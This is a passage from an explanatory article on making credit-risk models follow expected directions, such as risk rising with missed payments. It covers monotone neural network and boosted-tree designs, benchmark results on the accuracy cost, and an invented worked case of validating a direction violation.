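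Runje and Shankaranarayana keep ReLU for some units and use its reflection, min(0, z), for others. The reflection leaves negative numbers unchanged and turns positive ones into zero, so it never falls but does bend downward. With it, the repaired network becomes:

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.4v + 0.8 min(0, d + v − 5)

The predictions are the same as before, but now no weight is negative. The same algebra doesn't work for the original network, because it leaves a weight of −0.2 on missed payments.

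A third group of units uses an activation function whose output stays between −1 and 1. Runje and Shankaranarayana prove that a network with these units and k inputs needs at most k layers to approximate any continuous monotone function over a bounded range. Their best results came from much shallower networks.

Mikulincer and Reichman studied networks with non-negative weights whose units output only 0 or 1, and proved that four layers are always enough, however many inputs there are. Two layers are not always enough, as an example adapted from theirs shows. Suppose there are two kinds of delinquency, and the model should output 1 for a borrower with one of each and 0 for a borrower with two of the same kind or none at all. Any unit that is off for the borrower with none but on for the borrower with one of each must have at least half of its total weight on one kind, so it will also be on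 for a borrower with two of that kind. A two-layer model's outputs for the two borrowers with only one kind of delinquency must therefore add up to at least 1, so they can't both be 0.

These results show that a suitable network exists, but not that a bank could train it. For a function of ten inputs, each scaled from zero to one, Mikulincer and Reichman's formula gives a size of about 12 quadrillion units for a network that approximates the function to within 0.1, even if the function's overall slope never exceeds 1. They also prove that some monotone functions need exponentially many units in a network whose weights can't be negative, but far fewer in an ordinary network.

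Sartor and colleagues extended the four-layer result to ReLU by alternating layers that use ReLU with layers that use its reflection. ReLU is flat below a threshold and its reflection is flat above one, so applying both gives a ramp that is flat on either side. As the ramp gets steeper it approaches a step, and combinations of steps can approximate any monotone function.

They also show that ReLU can be used throughout if every weight is zero or negative. Each layer then reverses the order, so an even number of layers restores it. But such a network is hard to start training. If the inputs are positive and the constants start at zero, every unit in the first layer outputs zero and provides no gradient. Sartor and colleagues therefore leave the weights unrestricted and make the activation depend on their sign:

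output = (positive weights) × ReLU(z) + (negative weights) × ReLU(−z) + constant

When z rises, ReLU(−z) falls or stays the same, and multiplying it by a negative weight turns any fall into a rise. In this form, the repaired network is:

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.4v − 0.8 ReLU(5 − d − v)

The predictions are again unchanged. The weight of −0.8 makes predicted risk rise with missed payments, so a reviewer who read it as a coefficient would get the direction wrong.

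### Other ways to guarantee a direction

A min-max network is easier to read. It has several groups of linear formulas, all with non-negative coefficients. It takes the highest value in each group and then returns the lowest of those. The repaired network is a simple case, with one formula in each group:

log-odds of default = the lower of (−6 + 0.8d + 1.2v) and (−2 + 0.4v)

In effect, the model scores each applicant on two scorecards and uses the lower predicted risk. Another missed payment can't lower the predicted risk on either scorecard, so it can't lower the result. The scorecard that sets an applicant's score also gives the slopes for that applicant, all with the expected sign.

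Min-max networks can approximate any continuous monotone function, but Runje and Shankaranarayana said they were very difficult to train and that nobody used them in practice. Tan cites a smoother version from 2024 that made training easier. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes a variant that passes each group's maximum through a small monotone network before taking the minimum.

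A lattice is a table of values at fixed grid points, and it interpolates predictions for other applicants from the surrounding points. To make it monotone in missed payments, the developer requires each stored value to be at least as high as the one for the next lower number of missed payments. The original two-input network's table of probabilities would fail this requirement because its bottom row drops from 31.0% at three missed payments to 26.9% at four.

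Even with two grid points per input, the table needs 1,024 values for ten inputs and about a trillion for 40, so developers combine many small lattices that each cover a few inputs. Runje and Shankaranarayana described deep lattice networks, which stack lattices in layers, as the most widely used monotone method at the time, but found that they were rigid and needed many parameters.

Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, train a network to produce the slope instead of the score. They force its output, g, to be positive and integrate it. Applied to missed payments, with z standing for the other inputs, this gives:

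log-odds of default = β(z) + ∫₀ᵈ g(t, z) dt

Raising d extends the integral of a positive function, so the log-odds must rise. Apart from being positive, g can take any shape, and both g and β can depend on z in any way. The guarantee therefore covers only d. The simplest way to guarantee a direction for utilization too is to give it its own integral and keep each of the two inputs out of the other's g and out of β, but then missed payments and utilization can't interact. The software approximates the integral with a weighted sum, which could fall slightly as d rises if it uses too few points, so a validator should check the computed score as well as the formula.

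Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network whose slopes can be positive or negative, but they limit how steep those slopes can be. If the slope for each input stays between −λ and λ, adding λ times that input to the output shifts its slope to between 0 and 2λ. In the original two-input network, the last term's slope can be as low as −1, but the direct term for missed payments adds only 0.8. Raising 0.8 to 1 would remove the violation.

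Nolte and colleagues enforce the limit by scaling down each layer's weights whenever they get too large. The limit has to apply to each slope separately. If it applied to the combined length of the slopes, two inputs couldn't both have a slope of −λ, so the model could never be flat in both at once after the addition. Ordinary ReLU networks also struggle to reach the limit, so they use an activation function that sorts the units' values in small groups, which changes the order of the values without shrinking them.

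The developer must choose a λ large enough to fit the data. With λ = 0.5, one more delinquency could add at most 1 to the log-odds, but the first 90-day delinquency added 1.7 in Chen and Ye's additive model. Nolte and colleagues tested the design on loan defaults. They required predicted risk to rise with bankruptcies and debt relative to income, and to fall with credit score, length of employment and income.

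Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees instead of neural networks, and Tan describes monotone constraints on them as increasingly standard in credit modeling. Each tree sorts applicants into groups with yes/no questions and adds a small amount to each group's log-odds. With a constraint on missed payments, the algorithm can use the question "more than two missed payments?" only if the "yes" side gets at least as much as the "no" side. It also sets a limit between the two amounts, and later questions can't move either side's amounts across it. As a result, more missed payments never lower the log-odds when other inputs are equal, either in a single tree or in the sum of all the trees. The prediction stops changing once an input passes its last cutoff, so an applicant using 150% of a credit limit may get the same prediction as one using 110%.

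### Additive networks and readable curves

An additive neural network comes closest to giving a validator a coefficient table. Like the pneumonia model that revealed the asthma effect, it adds up one curve per input, but it learns each curve with a separate small neural network. The validator can plot each curve and read its slope at any point as a coefficient. If the curve for missed payments rises by 0.5 between one and two, the second missed payment multiplies the odds of default by 1.65 for every applicant.

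Checking directions is easy because each curve depends on only one input. A curve made from 20 ReLU units has at most 21 straight pieces, so a computer can check every slope. Chen and Ye used smooth curves with just two units each and applied a penalty at evenly spaced points, raising it until no violations remained. A penalty doesn't guarantee the right direction between those points, but violations there are unlikely when the curve is smooth, has one input, and is checked on a fine grid.

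They tested the approach on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, whose records showed how many months behind they were in each of six months. Without constraints, the curve for the latest month fell once the delay exceeded two months, and the curves for two earlier months fell more sharply. With the penalty, none of the six curves fell.

However, an additive model can't represent interactions, including the one in the repaired two-input network. It also struggles with strong pairwise monotonicity, as in the case of the borrower who gains by paying later. Chen and Ye therefore developed monotone groves, which keep separate curves for most inputs but feed the three delinquency counts into one joint network. The table compares what the additive model and the grove add to the log-odds as a borrower falls further behind:

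| Borrower's record | Additive model | Grove |
|---|---|---|
| One delinquency each of 30, 60 and 90 days | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| The 30-day delinquency reaches 60 days | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| One of the 60-day delinquencies then reaches 90 days | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The grove ranks the records correctly, but it relies on penalties for all three kinds of monotonicity, and Chen and Ye acknowledged that no certification method was yet available for these. Their published pseudocode also stops training as soon as any one of the three penalties reaches zero, although they write that all three should. A bank that followed the pseudocode exactly could end up with a model that still violates monotonicity.

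A bank can prove that the model treats delinquency counts in the expected directions by checking every combination. Chen and Ye published the grove's values for the 27 combinations of zero, one or two delinquencies of each length. All of the required comparisons hold, but several are ties at the one decimal place shown, so the bank would need the unrounded values. Counts from zero to eight would give 729 combinations, which a computer can check instantly. Because the grove adds the joint delinquency term to its other terms, the result would hold for every applicant whose counts fall within that range.

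The developer can also avoid the penalties by switching to cumulative counts of delinquencies that lasted at least 30, 60 and 90 days. A network that is monotone by construction in all three counts also satisfies strong pairwise monotonicity, and the counts can still interact.

### Payment histories

Tan's design meets the stricter rule for payment histories, which applies the direction to every month, by reducing each history to two running statistics. If xₜ is the exposure in month t, such as credit card utilization, they are:

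eₜ = α eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ)

mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ))

The first is a weighted total, often called an exponentially weighted average, in which older months count for less. The second is the highest value so far. The score after the last month is F(e, m). The network learns the decay α and the functions g₁, g₂ and F. The decay must be between 0 and 1, and none of the functions can fall as their inputs rise.

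Suppose α is 0.5 and g₁ and g₂ leave utilization unchanged. A borrower who used 20%, 40% and 60% of the limit over three months has a weighted total of 85 and a maximum of 60. If the first month had been 60% instead, the weighted total would be 95 and the maximum would still be 60, so the predicted risk would be at least as high.

The proof goes through the history month by month. If no month's exposure is lower, then g₁(xₜ) can't be lower, and adding a positive fraction of last month's total preserves the order. Taking a maximum and applying F also preserve it. Tan's learned functions use non-negative weights with an S-shaped activation function, because ReLU would rule out effects that taper off.

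The guarantee also holds under dropout, which developers can use to estimate uncertainty by switching off random units and comparing the predictions. Dropout multiplies the non-negative weights by zero or a positive number, so every version of the network is still monotone.

Two statistics can't capture everything about a payment history. In tests on artificial data, Tan trained the weighted total to reproduce statistics that analysts calculate by hand. It matched the number of months above a limit and the latest month's value almost perfectly, with rank correlations above 0.996. The correlation was 0.92 for the longest run of months above a limit, 0.83 for the lowest month, and 0.63 for a statistic that used only the early months. A lender that cares more about three consecutive months over the limit than three scattered ones can add the longest run as another statistic, since raising any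 month's exposure can't shorten that run.

Lenders can also get the guarantee without a recurrent network by calculating averages and maximums by hand and feeding them to monotone boosted trees. Tan's design has the advantage of learning the decay and the functions from the data, and a validator can still read α and plot g₁ and g₂.

### What a monotone model can still get wrong

Guaranteeing an effect's direction doesn't ensure that its size is sensible. In the repaired two-input network, an applicant who has used the whole credit limit has a 40.1% probability of default whether they have missed one, two, three or four payments. Chen and Ye saw something similar in the Taiwan data, where the constrained curve for the latest month was almost flat beyond a two-month delay. They called this "undoubtedly incorrect in practice", though they thought a lender could ignore it if a two-month delay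 was already enough to signal high risk. A developer could guarantee a minimum effect by adding a fixed amount, such as 0.1 per missed payment, to the log-odds from a monotone network. The design by Nolte and colleagues limits how large an effect can be, because no slope can exceed 2λ.

An effect's size can also vary between applicants, except in additive models. In the repaired network, each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by 2.2 for someone using a quarter of their credit limit, but only the first missed payment matters for someone using all of it. The validator still has to find such interactions and decide whether they make sense.

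Inputs without an expected direction can undermine the constraints on the others. Suppose borrowers who are four months late default less often than those three months late because debt collectors pursue them harder. A constraint prevents the model from lowering predicted risk as the delay grows. But if the number of calls from collectors is an unconstrained input, the model can learn that more calls mean lower risk. A borrower who falls further behind and gets more calls could then receive a better score. This doesn't violate the constraint, which applies only between borrowers with the same number of calls.

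Preprocessing can reverse a direction before the data reach the model. A monotone network trained on Grebenar's weight-of-evidence codes would keep the reversal in the earnings ratio, because its guarantee applies to the codes and not to the ratios. Splitting applicants between models can cause a similar problem. If a bank uses one monotone network for borrowers with up to two missed payments and another for everyone else, predicted risk could drop when a borrower misses a third payment.

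The validator should therefore run the direction tests on the whole process, from the raw application to the final score. This also catches programming errors, such as a layer where the developer forgot to apply the constraint. If the model is supposed to be monotone by construction, even one violation means there is an error in the code or the data preparation.

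## What directional constraints cost and when to impose them

A model constrained to follow the expected directions can't use every pattern in its training data, so it may predict defaults less accurately than an unconstrained one. A bank can measure the difference by training both versions and comparing their accuracy on borrowers excluded from training.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks defaulters above non-defaulters, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0, so a lower score is better. A borrower with a 20% predicted probability of default contributes 0.64 to that average by defaulting and 0.04 by repaying.

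Koklev defined the price of monotonicity as the percentage by which a measure worsens when the developer adds constraints. For AUC:

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%

A fall in AUC from 0.800 to 0.792 is a loss of 1%. Losses look small on this scale because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The same fall removes 2.7% of the model's advantage over guessing.

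### Boosted trees on five credit datasets

Koklev's benchmark covers XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three software libraries for gradient-boosted trees. For each dataset and library, Koklev trained a constrained and an unconstrained model on the same borrowers and tuned both over the same grid of up to 625 settings. To measure uncertainty, Koklev used a paired bootstrap, resampling the test borrowers 1,000 times and scoring both models on each resample. An unusually easy or hard set of borrowers therefore affects both models alike.

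In the table, the prices for correct directions are averages over the three libraries. Koklev tested reversed directions only with XGBoost.

| Dataset | Training / test records | Inputs with a direction | AUC price | Brier price | AUC price, directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 / 225,277 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 / 45,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
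| German consumer credit | 700 / 300 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 / 9,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 / 3,151 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 4% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraints caused almost no loss in performance. CatBoost's Brier score on Lending Club improved by 0.2%, which can happen when a constraint stops a model from fitting noise. The German figures are too uncertain to interpret because the test set has only 300 borrowers. The 95% interval for XGBoost runs from a gain of 1.0% to a loss of 3.2%.

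The Polish result is the important exception. The constraints also reduced the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the models picked out the rare bankruptcies, by 14% to 16%. The higher Brier score therefore reflects more than probabilities that are uniformly too high or too low, so the bank couldn't fix it by rescaling alone. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too restrictive for a sample of this size.

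Another possibility is that some of the 41 directions are wrong over part of their inputs' range. Most of these inputs are financial ratios, and in the Croatian model the effect of the earnings-to-debt ratio reversed at its lowest values. Koklev proposes that developers reconsider their directions if the performance loss from imposing them is close to the loss from imposing the opposite ones. For XGBoost on the Polish data, the loss was 2.3% with the correct directions and only about 1.6 times that with the reversed ones. Releasing the constraints one at a time would show whether a few of them cause most of the loss.

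Across the five datasets, reversing the directions lowered XGBoost's AUC by an average of 8.6%, while imposing the correct ones lowered it by 0.9%. This is good evidence that the directions are right overall, but weak evidence for any one of them, because reversing them all at once can't show whether a particular one is wrong.

Some banks would probably lose more predictive performance than Koklev's models did. Koklev checked each direction against the training data and left ambiguous inputs unconstrained, so most of the constraints agreed with the data before the models were trained. A bank that imposes a direction against its data should expect a larger loss. Koklev also split each dataset into training and test records only once, so the bootstrap intervals don't show how much the loss would change with different training data.

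### Neural networks

Boosted trees may not be a good guide to neural networks, and Koklev left that comparison to later work. Chen and Ye reported in 2022 that their monotone additive networks were as accurate as ordinary networks on two public credit datasets, and clearly more accurate than logistic regression. But their ordinary network had one hidden layer of two units, which they found was enough for these data. The result therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a bank would lose to constraints if it needed a larger network.

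Tan compared the monotone payment-history network with two standard recurrent networks, which also read a history one step at a time. Tan generated artificial 24-step histories and assigned defaults using five known rules. For all five rules, the monotone network's AUC was within 0.0025 of the better unconstrained network's. In a separate test on two of the rules, the AUCs differed by no more than 0.001 even when the unconstrained network had 199,297 parameters and the monotone one had 6,788.

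One would expect the constraint to reduce performance very little on these data, because true risk never fell when exposure rose under any of the rules, and the rules used the same kinds of statistics as the monotone network. Tan treats the comparison as a check that the design works. It can't show how much the constraint would reduce performance on real borrowers, whose default rates may sometimes fall as exposure rises.

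One of Tan's tests shows that a loss of AUC under a directional constraint can come from the network's design rather than the direction. A four-parameter version of the monotone network lost 0.009 of AUC on a rule in which the effect of exposure tapers off. The direction was correct, but the network was too simple to represent the tapering. A bank that uses a ReLU network with non-negative weights could likewise blame the direction for a loss caused by the network's convexity. Before concluding that a directional constraint reduces AUC, the developer should try a monotone network that can represent both convex and concave effects.

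The same experiments show that a network can match a monotone one in accuracy and still often get the direction of an effect wrong. On two of the rules, Tan tested pairs of histories in which one had higher exposure. The unconstrained networks ranked 39% to 40% of the pairs the wrong way round, although their AUC was almost the same as the monotone network's. Some of those pairs came from a deliberate search for violations, and Tan counted even tiny violations. But with random increases in exposure, the rate was still 10% to 14% on one rule and 32% to 41% on the other. The true risk always followed the expected direction, so every violation was a network error.

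### Comparing two monotone models

Tan objects to using an unconstrained model as the baseline for judging how much directional constraints reduce predictive performance. A lender that feeds averages, maximums and counts to monotone boosted trees already has the directional guarantee and isn't considering giving it up. It would be more useful for such a lender to know whether a monotone network that learns its own summaries predicts better than a monotone model that uses summaries chosen by an analyst.

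With 50,000 training histories, Tan's network beat boosted trees with engineered summaries by 0.001 to 0.004 of AUC on three of the five main rules and tied on the other two. Its lead was larger when the analyst had chosen unsuitable summaries. One set included weighted totals in which each month counted for at least half as much as the next. When each month really counted for a tenth as much as the next, trees using this set trailed the network by 0.019. Trees using a set that included the latest month's value trailed by only 0.0004. Combining the two sets gave 19 summaries and kept the network's lead below 0.004 at every rate of decay tested.

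Tan also wrote rules that depended on a statistic neither approach was designed to capture. The table gives the AUC of four monotone models:

| Default depends on | Engineered summaries, boosted trees | Learned summaries | Raw monthly values, boosted trees | Summaries including the right statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run above a limit | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.833 |
| Exposure in the early months | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.760 | 0.761 |
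| Lowest month | 0.682 | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.783 |

Including the right statistic mattered more than whether a network or an analyst built the summaries. Boosted trees trained on the raw monthly values came close without anyone having to guess the right statistic, but they needed more data. With 1,000 training histories instead of 50,000, they trailed the network by 0.018 on one of the main rules.

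These results all come from artificial data, so the gaps may differ in size on a bank's portfolio. Tan's objection is still sound for a lender that already uses constrained trees, but Koklev's comparison is the relevant one for a lender whose alternative is an unconstrained model. Neither study measures how much predictive performance a lender would lose under Tan's stricter rule for monthly figures, because Tan excluded trends from both sides of the comparison and Koklev constrained the inputs as supplied.

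### The evidence that a constraint removes

Directional constraints can reduce accuracy, and they also remove a check that validators had with scorecards. The data determined the sign of each scorecard coefficient and could have produced the wrong one, so seeing the expected sign gave the validator some evidence that the data and the expectation were sound. An imposed sign gives no such evidence, because it would match the expectation whatever the data contained.

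Suppose one input in ten has a serious fault, such as reversed coding, and an unconstrained model shows the expected direction for 98% of sound inputs and 20% of faulty ones. When the validator sees the expected direction, the chance that the input is faulty falls from 10% to about 2%. In a constrained model, the chance stays at 10%.

Scorecard developers also gave up some of this evidence when they dropped variables with the wrong sign, as Grebenar did. But they saw the wrong signs first and could ask what had caused them, whereas a constraint imposed from the start prevents wrong signs from appearing. If the pneumonia researchers had required asthma to raise the risk of death, their additive model would probably have given it no effect. The model would have passed a sign check, and the researchers might never have learned that aggressive treatment was protecting those patients.

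The remedy is to fit an unconstrained model to the same data and see where it disagrees with the constrained one. Koklev recommends plotting each input's curve from both models. In the Taiwan data, for example, the unconstrained model's predicted risk dipped in places as the repayment delay grew, and the constraint removed those dips. A flat stretch in the constrained curve is worth checking because it may mark a range where the data showed the opposite trend.

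The validator can also compare the two models' decisions. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which reflects the experience of large banks, describes lenders that examine which consumers a new model would approve or reject differently from the old one. Applied to the constrained and unconstrained models, this "swap-set" analysis identifies the applicants whose outcomes the constraints change. The bank can check default rates only for people it lent to, so the comparison will be least informative for applicants it used to reject.

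Some of the disagreement will be noise. Tan's unconstrained networks had many violations even though the true risk had none. The validator should therefore train several unconstrained models from different random starts and measure how much they disagree with one another. If the constrained model differs from them no more than they differ from one another, the validator can learn little about the constraint from the disagreement.

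The bank should make this comparison before deciding which constraints to impose. If credit knowledge supports a direction and the unconstrained models mostly follow it, the constraint will usually reduce accuracy very little and will protect applicants whose values fall where data is sparse. If neither credit knowledge nor the models show a clear direction, the bank should leave the input unconstrained. A legal requirement such as the age rule applies regardless of any lost accuracy, but the comparison can still reveal a fault in the data.

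Validators can raise these questions before the model is finished. According to FinRegLab, many banks let them comment on the main design choices during development, because a serious objection at the end can mean extensive rework. Validators could review the list of directional constraints at that stage.

### Judging a violation

When a plot shows a relationship that changes direction, FinRegLab suggests that lenders consider whether the relationship is intuitive, whether to reword the reason given to rejected applicants, and whether to constrain the model. Its example is total credit. Very little credit may mean a short history, and a great deal may mean heavy debt, so both can be risky. A constraint in either direction would make the model less accurate for one of these groups. Some lenders require most relationships to be monotone but allow exceptions that are particularly strong and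 intuitive.

This is sensible advice about relationships that lenders already understand. But intuition is too lenient a test for an unexpected violation, because someone can nearly always think of a plausible explanation after seeing the result. The partial dependence plots that FinRegLab recommends can also hide violations. A validator who has found a violation by testing the model directly needs evidence about what caused it.

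The violation has five main possible causes. It may be noise in the training, affect only inputs that no applicant could have, come from a fault in the data, or be a true exception, or the bank may have stated the direction wrongly. It makes sense to check them in that order, since a convincing explanation of a true exception can't be trusted if the data are faulty.

### A worked case

The figures in this example are invented. A bank wants to use a network to decide which credit card customers should get a higher limit. The bank's register of directions requires predicted risk to rise with missed payments. The validator finds that for customers at or near their limit, a fourth missed payment lowers the predicted probability of default from 31% to 27%.

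To check for noise, the validator retrains the network 20 times, using a new random start and a new resample of the training data each time. The prediction falls in 17 of the 20 networks. The validator then looks at 100,000 customers whom the developers had set aside. Among those near their limit, 31.0% of customers with three missed payments defaulted, compared with 26.5% of those with four. The difference is 4.5 percentage points (95% interval about 0.5 to 8.5), so the network has learned a pattern that is in the data.

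The two groups contain 2,000 customers, so the violation occurs on real inputs. If it had occurred only on impossible inputs, the bank could have refused to score those records and kept the network unchanged.

Next, the validator traces the recorded outcomes back to the bank's account system. The bank sells some overdue accounts to collection agencies, and Chen and Ye give such sales as one reason for misleading patterns in delinquency data. The system marks a sold account as closed, and the developers counted closed accounts as repaid, even though selling an account at a loss is a default under the bank's definition.

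| Customers near their limit | Three missed payments | Four missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 1,200 | 800 |
| Recorded defaults | 372 (31.0%) | 212 (26.5%) |
| Sold accounts recorded as repaid | 24 | 92 |
| Corrected defaults | 396 (33.0%) | 304 (38.0%) |

After the correction, the default rate rises with the fourth missed payment, which matches the direction in the register. The validator rejects the network, and the developers have to correct the outcomes and retrain it. The direction stays in the register, and the bank can now impose it with little loss of accuracy.

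If the developers had imposed the constraint from the start, the violation would never have appeared. A monotone model can't reproduce a fall from 31.0% to 26.5%, so its best fit to the recorded data would have given both groups their combined rate of 29.2%. It would have passed every direction test while understating the actual risk by 4 percentage points for one group and 9 for the other.

Suppose instead that the recorded outcomes were correct. The validator would look for a true exception, and might find that the bank offers a repayment plan after the fourth missed payment. Of the 800 customers with four missed payments, 500 are on a plan and 20% of them default. Of the other 300, 37% default, compared with 31% of customers with three missed payments.

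The exception is real, but it comes from the plan. Raising these customers' limits because of it would be risky, since a plan that works at the present limit may not work at a higher one. The sensible restriction is to send customers on plans to a loan officer instead of using the model. The developers can then retrain the network without those customers and impose the directional constraint.

If the validator found no cause, the bank could still constrain the model. Predicting a 29.2% default rate for both groups would overstate the recorded rate by 2.7 points for customers with four missed payments and understate it by 1.8 points for those with three. Those errors are small enough to accept to avoid rewarding a customer who misses another payment. The bank should record that the default rate was lower for customers with four missed payments than for those with three, and check again when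 it has more outcomes.

The remaining possibility is that the register is wrong, which is unlikely for missed payments but quite possible for utilization. FinRegLab notes that models often learn that people who use little of their credit are riskier than moderate users. If 6% of customers with unused cards default, compared with 3% of light users, and the pattern holds in new data, the bank should accept it and amend the register. It would also be false to tell a rejected applicant with an unused card that their "credit usage [is] too high".

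One way to build this into the model is to add a yes/no input for an unused card and require risk to rise with utilization among all other customers. The model would satisfy both constraints, but a customer's predicted risk would still fall when they started using a card. The register has to list this drop as a permitted exception, or the next validator will report it as a violation. Because the bank changed the rule after seeing the results, the validator should test the new version on customers whose data wasn't used to make the change.
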